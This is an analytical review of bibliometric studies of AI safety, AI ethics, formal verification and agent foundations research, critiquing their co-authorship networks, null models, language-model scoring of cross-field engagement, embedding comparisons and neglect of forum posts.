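Co-authors can be more likely to have the same label even if nobody prefers their own community, because a shared paper counts towards both authors' labels. Suppose every author has three papers, and each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, whoever writes it. Authors are labelled by the type that makes up most of their papers. If two authors share only one paper, and it is about safety, each is a safety author unless both of their other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of 1/4. The probability that both are safety authors is therefore 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the probability that both are ethics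 authors is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. They have the same label 62.5 per cent of the time, and r is 0.25. If they share two of their three papers, they have the same label 75 per cent of the time, and r is 0.5.

The effect is weaker for people with many papers, since one shared paper out of twenty makes little difference. But Roytburg and Miller include everyone with two papers or more, and research groups often publish several papers by nearly the same authors. Neither of their null models corrects for this. Shuffling the authors' labels makes the labels independent of the papers, and rewiring the links connects people who share no paper, so the effect appears only in the real network.

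Shuffling the papers' labels and then relabelling the authors would fix the problem. One could also label the co-authors in each pair using only papers they wrote without each other. If Ana and Ben have a joint paper, Ana's label would come from her papers without Ben, and Ben's from his without Ana. This would exclude people who have only published together, but it would come much closer to measuring whether researchers choose collaborators from their own side.

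The paper network largely avoids the problem, because each paper is labeled from its own title and abstract. Its r is 0.40, well below the 0.66 for authors. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a small number of interdisciplinary authors, who make the literature look more connected than the people are. That may be part of the explanation, but one would also expect this difference if the author labels exaggerate the divide.

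The paper network is also biased, because an author with 20 papers creates 190 links among them, while an author with two creates one. It therefore mostly reflects prolific authors, who have had more chances to work in both fields. The right figure for a typical researcher is probably between the two figures.

Removing the best-connected people from the author network raises homophily from 83.1 per cent to 85.8 per cent after 100 removals and 90.7 per cent after 400. The natural interpretation, which Roytburg and Miller adopt, is that these people connect the communities. But they are also likely to have the most papers. Those who remain have shorter records, so shared papers have more influence on their labels, and measured homophily would tend to rise even if the people removed had no special role in connecting the communities.

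### Whether a few brokers hold the communities together

The study's other main claim is that contact between the communities depends on very few people. The top 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 5 per cent lie on 88.1 per cent. (The Roytburg and Miller abstract attributes this last result to 5 per cent of *papers*, but the table behind it counts authors.)

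In the shuffled networks, where labels are assigned at random, the top 1 per cent still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths between the two "communities", and the top 5 per cent on 86.4 per cent. So about nine-tenths of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics, and exists because some people, like the professor in the earlier example, have very many co-authors. The remaining five percentage points are statistically significant but small.

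Randomly rewiring the links while keeping each person's number of co-authors the same lowers the figure for the top 1 per cent to 38.3 per cent. The real network is therefore more centralised than the random one. Research groups and repeated collaborations would produce this difference in almost any field.

Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to test how much the links between the two fields depended on them. They write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the random ones, but their figures for the top 5 per cent don't support this.

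| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Over 200 removals, the share falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links. The share for the top 1 per cent drops to zero after 100 removals in the real network, and it also drops to zero in both random networks. The paper presents this drop as a sign of extreme fragility, but the likely reason is that the list of top authors was fixed in advance, so removing 100 people removed everyone on it.

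These percentages show what share of the paths between authors passes through the top authors, not how fragile the links between safety and ethics are. That share can fall because other people have become intermediaries. To show that the links are fragile, we would need to know how many safety–ethics pairs lose every path to each other when the top authors are removed, and whether pairs within safety or within ethics are less often disconnected.

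### How far apart the researchers are

Average path lengths within and between the communities are similar, so Roytburg and Miller measure how many pairs of researchers are connected within a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. They conclude that the path to collaboration is "structurally impeded". The published version omits the breakdown by community, which changes the interpretation of this result.

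| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher. Safety authors are well connected to each other, while ethics authors are not, perhaps because ethics research includes more small teams from different disciplines. At three steps, however, cross-community pairs are the least likely to be connected. By seven steps, the gap between cross-community pairs and the average for the two communities has shrunk to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant. The divide therefore affects who a researcher's close collaborators are much more than who is reachable through several intermediaries.

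The 21.5 per cent baseline is also suspicious. When labels are random, every kind of pair is equally well connected on average, so the expected figure for safety–ethics pairs is the average over all pairs in the network. If the network contained only the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, that average would be about 18.6 per cent. To reach 21.5 per cent with only two groups, safety authors would have to make up 83 per cent of the total.

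The most plausible explanation is that the shuffling included mixed authors, who are better connected, while the 16.9 per cent covers only pure authors. In that case, 2.9 of the 4.6 points of apparent shortfall arise because mixed authors have more connections, and only 1.7 points reflect distance between the communities. "Safety researcher" would also have a narrower meaning here than in the homophily results.

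### A network of safety papers alone

Doctoral students at Columbia mapped co-authorship in AI safety but did not compare it with AI ethics. Their network is useful here because it shows the internal structure of one of the two communities. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their choices against four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references of a safety textbook. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

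Over 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of joint papers links any two of them. This is weaker evidence of unity than it sounds. In the first invented network, Chen and Dara's one joint paper was enough to put all five authors in a single component. The 200 papers also average at least nine authors each, and long author lists make a single large component more likely.

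The students also found that a small group connects much of the network. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors have more than one affiliation across their papers, but they make up over 60 per cent of those in the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Safety research therefore relies on a few people to connect its own researchers, so relying on a few people to connect safety and ethics is not in itself a sign of an unusual rift between the two fields.

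The role of career moves is harder to establish. Someone with only one paper in the corpus lies on no shortest paths between other people, because all their co-authors are already linked to each other. They also have little chance to show a change of employer. People with several papers are therefore more likely both to be brokers and to have several affiliations, so the two would be correlated even if changing jobs connected no one. Comparing people with the same number of papers would control for this.

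The students also built a network of institutions, where assortativity was only 0.087. They take this as support for the idea that collaboration between institutions holds the field together. But a network of this kind has no links for papers written entirely inside one organisation, so papers that a company laboratory publishes on its own don't count towards its insularity in this figure. The students describe Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as insular for a different reason, which is that these companies produce the most papers but rank well below elite universities in centrality. The 0.087 isn't comparable with the 0.66 for safety and ethics, because the two figures measure different divisions among different nodes.

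Readers on the forum LessWrong objected mainly to the choice of papers. One pointed out that the corpus covered research fellowships poorly, although MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Adding the papers listed on these programmes' websites would bring the corpus to 400 or 500 papers. The omission could also affect the finding about universities, since fellowships borrow mentors from elsewhere and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation. The students accepted that the prominence of universities might be an artefact and said they would check.

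Another reader thought that a corpus drawn from a few people's idea of the canon would shape the conclusions, and noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, just one of the 200 in the corpus. Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance it. Her answer is fair, but it leaves open how much a different corpus would change the results. The students plan to repeat the analysis on a larger corpus with a less selective rule, though they worry that selecting papers by keyword would misrepresent a field with so many kinds of participant.

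The network also lacks a comparison field. Thieser wrote that the team had considered using another area of computer science, or another new technology with close ties to industry, such as blockchain mechanism design. A reader had suggested research on AI capabilities instead. She thought that would make a richer story but a weaker test of whether AI safety is unusual, presumably because the two fields share many people and employers. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether dependence on a few mobile researchers is peculiar to AI safety or normal for a young field with industry funding.

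*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a conference abstract that seems to come from the same project, treats this arrangement as productive. It describes AI safety as a "trading zone" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange knowledge and resources while remaining distinct. The same could be true of safety and ethics. Two communities that seldom write together might still exchange what they need through a few people, and a co-authorship network would look much the same either way.

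### Explanations and recommendations

Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to two arguments. Some ethics researchers think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that are already happening. Some engineers think calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to act on when building a model. People do make both arguments, but the network data can't show that these disagreements are why people don't write together. Different employers, methods and conferences could produce the same pattern among researchers who don't disagree.

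Researchers' own accounts give some support to the more mundane explanations. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, mainly about why the field does so little research with human participants. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than others did, and they valued research with human participants less. Researchers described obstacles that included unfamiliar methods, shortages of time, money and participants, and pressure from mentors and institutions.

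The survey doesn't match the safety–ethics divide exactly, since someone who designs algorithms to reduce bias is also a technical researcher. Most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two communities together, so the sample probably leaves out the people least interested in that goal.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the barriers are more social than intellectual, because the gap persists "despite significant thematic overlap". They give plausible examples of overlap, such as transparency and interpretability, but publish no measurement of it. The study is therefore evidence of isolation but leaves open whether there is fragmentation.

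Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks and mixed review panels. They also want joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral consortia (meetings for PhD students) that require technical and social scientists to write together. That requirement would raise the number of joint papers, but the increase would be weak evidence that the communities had become more useful to each other.

Jha and colleagues use the same study to argue for nearly the opposite: separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment work, because the clusters probably reflect different areas of expertise. Co-authorship gives that argument some support, since people tend to write with others who share or complement their skills. But Jha and colleagues treat the result as a finding about citations, and an r of 0.66 in co-authorship doesn't show how often the two communities cite each other.

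## How AI safety and AI ethics papers refer to each other

No published study appears to have counted the citations between AI safety and AI ethics papers. In the closest substitute, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to assess whether each of 3,555 papers referred to the other field and, if so, with what attitude. Their revised version of October 2026 reports that 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field. It also classes 95.4 per cent of all the papers as "disengaged" from the other field, though this figure is much weaker evidence of division than it may seem.

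### The two sets of papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Some of the organisations, such as Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, work almost entirely on safety. Others, such as Google Research, Meta and the Montreal institute Mila, publish on almost every area of machine learning, so the safety set includes general machine learning research. When one of the two authors labelled the papers by risk, the most common safety risk was "suboptimal modeling choices", which appeared 282 times, compared with 34 for systems that resist being shut down.

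The ethics set is narrow by comparison because it leaves out general machine learning and language-processing conferences. *Whose Safety?* identified 4,226 ethics papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 66 per cent of them appeared at such general conferences. The 75 per cent figure may therefore be too high for ethics research as a whole.

Sorting papers by origin also misclassifies some ethics papers as safety papers. A study of social harms by DeepMind staff would count as safety unless it appeared at FAccT or AIES. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, is probably an example. Such papers refer to ethics research, which makes the safety field appear to cite that research more than it does.

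### Two scores and four modes

The model received each paper's full text, along with the name of the set it came from, and gave it two scores.

| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses it as a field | Works within one field's framing, or treats the other field only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics from both as technical ingredients, or briefly acknowledges the other field's concerns |
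| 3 | Discusses its positions, or the tensions between the fields, as a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes those positions or that relationship the central topic | Builds a joint problem definition, method or proposal |

A paper that scores low on both engagement and integration is disengaged. High engagement with low integration is "radical confrontation", as in a polemic against the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "compartmentalized coexistence" for high integration with low engagement, where a paper handles both fields' concerns without discussing how the fields relate. "Critical bridging" requires high scores on both scales.

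| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 1,704 | 1,688 | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Some of the split between ethics and safety in this table is derived from percentages given elsewhere in the study.

The reference rates imply that roughly 1,150 of the papers refer to the other field. Only 163 papers fall outside the disengaged class, so about a thousand are classed as disengaged even though they refer to the other field. The reference rates are therefore a better measure of the share of papers that ignore the other field altogether, which is about two-thirds.

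### Who refers to whom, and in what tone

Forty per cent of the safety papers refer to ethics and only 25 per cent of the ethics papers refer to safety, although critics often accuse safety researchers of ignoring ethics. Timing may explain part of the difference. The ten conferences in *Whose Safety?* had 318 ethics papers in 2020 and only 34 safety papers, by a fairly narrow definition of safety, so someone writing for FAccT that year had little safety work to refer to. The definitions may also matter, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count privacy, transparency and accountability as ethics topics, and technical authors often mention these in an introduction or a closing statement.

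The difference in tone is larger. About 6 per cent of the ethics papers that refer to safety are confrontational, compared with about 1 per cent of the safety papers that refer to ethics. Ethics papers are not less constructive in general, since in both fields about 5 per cent of the papers that refer to the other field are bridging papers. The numbers of confrontational papers are small, 26 in ethics and 6 in safety, but if the fields were equally confrontational, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 times.

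The two groups publish different kinds of papers, so ethics researchers aren't necessarily more hostile than safety researchers. FAccT and AIES publish essays and social criticism, where arguing with another school of thought is normal. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that the share of legal, social science and ethics papers at the conference grew between 2018 and 2021. Most papers in the safety set are technical, and technical papers rarely include attacks on a whole field.

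Safety researchers have been dismissive of ethics concerns outside their papers. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, who was asked in a 2023 broadcast about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Neither remark would appear in a set of research papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may also miss posts on social media and forums such as LessWrong. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence of where each side publishes its criticism, but much weaker evidence of how much criticism there is.

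### How reliable the scores are

To check the model, people scored 272 of the papers themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes a big difference when one answer dominates. In *Whose Safety?*, two language models classified safety or ethics as either a real aim of each paper or a side note, and their labels matched on 85 per cent of papers. But both models used "real aim" so often that their labels would have matched on about 72 per cent by chance. Kappa was therefore only (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

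The people checking the scores initially agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which are "moderate" and "fair" on Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale. After seeing the model's reasons, they reconsidered, and kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, both "substantial".

The study's discussion of its limitations gives only the later pair of figures and describes the human check as independent, a description that fits the earlier pair better. Some of the improvement may be real, since the model had to support its scores with quotations and a person can easily miss one relevant paragraph in a long paper. But people also tend to defer to confident explanations, and the two pairs of figures don't show how much each effect contributed to the rise. A fresh reader could help by choosing between the human's reasons and the model's without knowing which was which.

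*Whose Safety?* used a simpler check. When its two models disagreed about a paper, one author labelled it from the title and abstract alone. This label matched the study's own in 96 of 131 cases.

Classification errors matter most for the rare modes. If the model wrongly moved 1 per cent of the disengaged papers into another mode, it would add 34 papers, a fifth of the current 163. Errors of this size would not change the finding that most papers are disengaged. The finding about confrontation is less certain because it is based on 32 papers, and a model that misclassified critical social science as polemic would produce the same asymmetry.

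### Whether a technical paper can be disengaged

One of the safety papers is about learning rates in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and another presents a method for generating images. Neither topic calls for much discussion of the ethics literature. The "disengaged" class groups these authors with any who know the ethics literature well and have decided to ignore it, although only the latter have a stance towards AI ethics.

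A bigger problem is that the scoring gives little credit for using the other field's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model that using the other field's concepts, methods or topics is not engagement by itself, and that showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination is not enough for integration. An ethics researcher could therefore take a paper's entire method from safety research, cite a dozen safety papers, and still be classed as disengaged.

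These rules suit the study's aim of classifying how the two fields handle their disagreement, but they are a poor way to judge whether researchers read each other's work, because adopting a paper's method is strong evidence of having read it.

The 95.4 per cent figure also has no baseline. One could be obtained by applying the same instructions to papers from two fields that nobody considers at odds, such as computer vision and speech recognition, or from two specialities within safety. Most papers in any field don't discuss another field's positions, so the share of disengaged papers would probably be above 90 per cent there too.

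Checking whether a paper has any references to the other field is more useful for studying what researchers read, but it doesn't measure how many such references there are. Suppose every paper has 40 references, and each reference in a safety paper has the same small chance of being to an ethics paper. For 40 per cent of safety papers to contain at least one such reference, that chance needs to be only about 1 in 80. The 25 per cent figure for ethics papers corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 140. A large minority of a field's papers can therefore refer to another field even when a tiny share of their references are to it. Longer reference lists would also raise the share of papers with at least one such reference, even if authors' interest in the other field stayed the same.

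### Abstracts that are growing more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the text of the two sets. They converted each paper into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity between each ethics paper and each safety paper from the same year. The average similarity has risen over time. They then compared each field's papers with the other field's average embedding. Safety papers have moved closer to the ethics average, with no comparable movement in the other direction.

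They suggest that the fields may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike. If ethics abstracts have grown more similar to abstracts in a third field, such as robotics, at the same rate as to safety abstracts, style is the more likely cause. A rise in similarity that began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would be harder to attribute to AI-assisted writing.

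Papers in the two fields can really become more similar without anyone reading the other field. For example, an embedding might have only three numbers, for how much a paper is about language models, games and hiring. In 2018, a safety paper on games would be (0, 1, 0) and an ethics paper on hiring would be (0, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity would be 0. If both authors had added language models to their work by 2025, their new papers would be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.5. The two authors may still know nothing of each other, since they only followed the same technology.

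According to *Whose Safety?*, safety papers have shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. The study found little sign that safety researchers were taking up the concerns of ethics. In 2020–22, 10.6 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, and in 2023–25, 11.3 per cent did. Over the whole period, 78 per cent of ethics abstracts mentioned such harm. Only 8.8 per cent of safety abstracts used ethics vocabulary.

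That evidence against convergence is weaker than it looks. The early figure comes from 17 of 160 papers, so the underlying share could have been anywhere from about 7 to 16 per cent, and a moderate rise or fall would not show. The labelling also makes a change harder to find, because *Whose Safety?* gives each paper a single class according to its main focus, and social bias in language models usually counts as ethics. If a safety researcher started to write mainly about bias, most of those papers would be classed as ethics and would not raise the safety class's share.

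Two papers can also cover the same subject but address different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that ethics researchers study whether the people affected by an automated decision can understand and act on an explanation of it, while safety researchers try to work out what happens inside the model. When a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers worry about its performance and ethics researchers worry about its fairness. In each case the abstracts will share many words, but an author may reasonably see no need to cite the other paper.

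The study has some evidence of this kind of overlap among disengaged papers. One author labelled every paper a second time, choosing freely from both fields' topic lists, and nobody else checked these labels. Of the labels given to disengaged ethics papers, 17 per cent came from the safety lists, and of those given to disengaged safety papers, 28 per cent came from the ethics lists. However, the lists contain some near-duplicates. "Jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) is on the safety list and "jailbreaking and cyberattacks" is on the ethics list, so the choice between them is partly arbitrary.

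A field's growth can also hold down its references to the other field. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Authors now have much more work from their own field to cite, but reference lists can't grow 38-fold to match, so the other field's share could shrink even as its subject matter became more relevant.

### The case for bridging and the case for distance

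Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for more critical bridging, starting from problems that both fields already study. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged class, about three-quarters of each field's papers deal with what should count as evidence that a system is safe. They quote an ethics paper's criticism that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they are supposed to measure. According to a safety paper, a supposed lie detector for language models may be picking up features such as negation instead of truth. Both criticisms concern whether a test measures what its designers think it does, and a joint account of this problem could serve both fields.

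Their stronger argument is that safeguards can interfere with each other. Methods that reduce toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups, and it is harder to train a system to be both robust and private than to be just one of these. A researcher who ignores the other field may therefore make its problems worse, as well as repeat its work.

They also claim that the fields are close on substance, partly because they found no significant difference between the modes for 14 of 15 themes. With so few papers, that isn't strong evidence of similarity. For example, 44 per cent of bridging papers discuss how to anticipate catastrophe while questioning how people frame it, compared with 21 per cent of coexistence papers, but this difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

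Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the confrontation category. The model recorded 1,254 stances towards particular risks and remedies, and only 1.4 per cent of them, about 17, contested the risk or remedy, fewer than the 32 papers classed as confrontational. Perhaps these papers criticise the other field's priorities while accepting that the individual risks are real. The model may also have labelled some disagreements with the milder "qualifies", which it used for 26 per cent of the stances. No one compared these labels with human judgement.

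Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that the two fields have reasons to keep some distance. Some disagreements are about values rather than facts, and they think a healthy field should preserve these instead of settling for a "false consensus". They also accept that confrontation or disengagement may sometimes work better than bridging, when bridging would weaken AI governance. Their study deliberately leaves out funding, lobbying and political philosophy, any of which might be the real reason the fields are divided.

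*Whose Safety?* argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose harm is at stake, and that safety research excludes harm to Black people because of the field's intellectual roots. Working together on shared problems, such as benchmarks, would not resolve this disagreement, and the paper's authors might reasonably fear that it would draw attention away from their criticism. The relative size of the two fields adds to the concern, since safety papers outnumbered ethics papers at the ten conferences for the first time in 2025. Bo and colleagues consider attention to the experiences of affected communities a distinctive feature of ethics research, and a merger with a larger, more technical field could easily displace it.

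The case for bridging AI safety and AI ethics seems stronger for specific problems where one field's remedy affects the other's than as a general call for everyone to engage with the other field. Papers that already do so focus more on values and governance than on technical questions.

### The missing citation count

Several projects have done related work without counting citations between the fields. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors, as did *What holds AI safety together*, a study by Columbia students. *Four Years of FAccT* maps citations, but only within ethics. It found one community of papers on fairness, another on explainability, and a large mixed one on social science, ethics and accountability. The explainability community was about as big as the fairness one but had weaker links to the others. Explainability is one of the subjects ethics shares most clearly with safety, so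 some of the ethics authors with the most reason to read safety work were only weakly connected to the rest of their own field.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) provides a method for comparing communities. It analysed 573,126 citations, labelled by type, among papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cited its own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. If the three communities were equal in size, a figure of 2.1 would mean that 70 per cent of a community's citations went to its own papers and 15 per cent to each of the others, a ratio of nearly five to one. At 2.7, the ratio would be 18 to one.

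The same could be done for safety and ethics with fairly little work, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published the details of all 3,555 papers. Someone would need to extract the reference lists from the PDFs, count citations separately in each direction, and compare papers with similar subjects and dates. The count would also test the language model's labels, since a paper labelled as never referring to the other field should not cite any of that field's papers.

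## Formal verification and agent foundations: what has been measured

None of the studies described so far counts citations or joint papers linking either formal verification or agent foundations to any other community. The belief that these researchers and everyone else ignore each other is therefore mostly an impression. The available evidence consists of studies that group both communities under AI safety, one clustering of alignment texts from 2022, and a few papers co-written by people from different communities.

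### How existing designs hide the two communities

Roytburg and Miller include "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees" in their list of safety terms, under interpretability and monitoring. None of their twelve conferences is a verification conference, so their network includes verification researchers only if they also publish in machine learning or a neighbouring field. These people mostly count as safety researchers, which hides any gap between the verification and safety communities.

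The language-model filter narrows the group further because it was instructed to reject papers on "traditional software engineering topics not specific to AI". This is sensible in a study of AI, but it excludes most of formal verification. Someone who proves a compiler correct belongs to that community as much as someone who proves properties of neural networks. The study took its safety terms from texts about safety, and none of the 58 works in its reference list is a work of formal verification.

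Keyword searches can miss even the best-known papers. The abstracts of *Logical Induction* and of Reluplex, the 2017 algorithm for proving properties of neural networks, mention neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning". For their 2025 review of 383 safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with an AI term and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Neither paper would have matched on title and abstract alone. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also followed citations from 11 influential papers, which could have found some of the missed papers, but that step supplied only 117 candidates, compared with 2,666 from the databases.

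The same review sorted its papers into eight types by the risk they address. The rarest type was "undesirable behavior". Its most cited papers were one on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown, and one on agents that modify their own code, both typical agent foundations topics. The small number of papers is weak evidence that few people study such questions, because the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work appears.

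In their 2026 study of safety and ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and labelled each paper with up to three strategies for reducing risk. Several labels cover work that the two communities do.

| Label | Group of strategies | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical foundations for machine learning and agents | Theoretical foundations | 145 |
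| Decision theory | Theoretical foundations | 74 |
| Game-theoretic models of AI ecosystems | Theoretical foundations | 66 |
| Formal theory of corrigibility | Theoretical foundations | 32 |
| Theory on bounded rationality | Theoretical foundations | 31 |
| Safety verification frameworks and standardised pipelines | Monitoring, detection and evaluation | 57 |
| Error bounds and formal verification | Monitoring, detection and evaluation | 44 |

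The five theoretical labels were used 348 times in total. Since a paper can have up to three of them, those uses could come from as few as 145 papers. Neither number is a count of agent foundations papers, because the first label combines the theory of agents with the theory of machine learning in general. The study also seems to define agent foundations broadly. One of the two papers it cites as examples, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, is closer to game theory than to the problems of an agent embedded in its world.

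Sorting papers by venue wouldn't solve this. The study's own example of work on corrigibility is a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, most of whom worked at MIRI. It appeared at a workshop on artificial intelligence and ethics, so sorting by venue would have put one of the best-known papers in agent foundations on the ethics side.

### Publishing on forums

Many agent foundations researchers publish first, and sometimes only, on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a more selective site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Authors can post without waiting for an editor or referee, and can revise their posts at any time. Readers vote on posts and debate them in the comments. Most posts have hyperlinks in the text instead of a reference list.

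One attraction is speed, and another is that few journals have suitable reviewers for this kind of work. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. It argues that this freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

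Web of Science and Scopus index journals, books and conference proceedings, so they miss forum posts and the links in them. An indexed paper may cite a post, but the reference can be hard to match. Roytburg and Miller's reference list gives the author of one post as "Alignment Forum". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a forum survey whose authors include "technicalities", "Stag" and "jordine", and the entry lists four of its five authors twice. A program that uses these entries uncorrected could include "Alignment Forum" in a network as a researcher.

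Leaving out posts can make agent foundations look either more or less isolated than it is. Suppose the community's posts contain 100 links to its own work and 10 to verification papers, while its preprints, written partly for outsiders, contain 5 of each. Then 15 of the 120 links, or 12.5 per cent, go to verification. In an index that covers only the preprints, the figure would be 50 per cent. Nobody knows which error is larger in practice, because nobody has compared the links in posts with the references in preprints by the same people.

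Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give a broader account of how the people on these forums work. According to a talk notice from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, their analysis covers forecasting, research, prize competitions, and community-building through forums and career advice. They treat these people as one AI safety community whose members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. If they are right, agent foundations researchers and many machine learning safety researchers hear about each other's work through channels that leave no citations. Both groups would then probably know each other's work better than either knows formal verification.

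People who use the same forum may still read different posts, since someone who follows only posts on language models can easily skip every proof. The dispute over whether experiments have any bearing on agent foundations also suggests that forum users share fewer standards of evidence than grouping them under one label implies.

### A clustering from 2022

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, is the only study here that analyses forum posts and preprints together. It collected alignment research from several sources and analysed articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv. It is now mainly of historical interest because it was finished before the release of ChatGPT and most of the recent growth in safety research.

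They converted each text into an embedding with a program called SPECTER, then sorted the results with k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats until nothing changes. With five centres, they got five clusters:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment;
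- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts and mathematics;
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about learning what people want.

Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reuses these clusters and places agent foundations within the foundational one. None of the five clusters is dedicated to formal verification. We can infer little from this, because k-means returns exactly as many clusters as the analyst requests, and a collection of alignment texts would contain few papers from verification conferences.

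The split between forum and arXiv is good evidence that the theorists published differently, but it may also have shaped the clusters. Forum posts often open in the first person with an anecdote or a question, while preprints have a conventional abstract. Some texts in the apparent foundations cluster could therefore be grouped by their forum style rather than their subject. *Embedded Agency* would be a good test because it exists as both a series of forum posts and a preprint. If the program placed the two versions far apart, it would be grouping texts by style.

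Nor can the clusters show who cites whom. Two groups of texts can use different vocabularies and still cite each other all the time. SPECTER complicates this further because its developers trained it on citations. Each training example had a paper q, a paper p that q cites, and a paper n that q does not cite. Writing d for the distance between two embeddings, the program received a penalty of

max(0, d(q, p) − d(q, n) + 1)

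If the cited paper is at distance 2 and the other paper is at distance 5, the penalty is 0. If the cited paper is at distance 4 and the other is at 3.5, the penalty is 1.5, and training moves the cited paper closer. After training, the program needs only a title and an abstract.

SPECTER was trained on citations among scientific papers in general, so its distances partly reflect which subjects cite each other across science. Papers on decision theory and image recognition seldom cite each other, so SPECTER might well place an alignment researcher's posts on those two subjects far apart, even if everyone in alignment cited them together. Counting citations between these clusters is still worthwhile, but the clusters are less independent of citation habits than clusters based on wording alone.

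The study also found that the number of articles per author varied widely, and that six researchers each had more than 60. Prolific authors tend to link to their own earlier posts, so a few people could account for much of a small community's apparent tendency to link to itself. Researchers who count forum links should report results with and without authors' links to their own posts.

### Papers written across the boundaries

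There are at least some direct ties between the two fields. Fallenstein, who co-wrote the corrigibility paper, also wrote *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) with Ramana Kumar, a verification researcher. It appeared at Interactive Theorem Proving, a conference for people who write proofs that computers can check.

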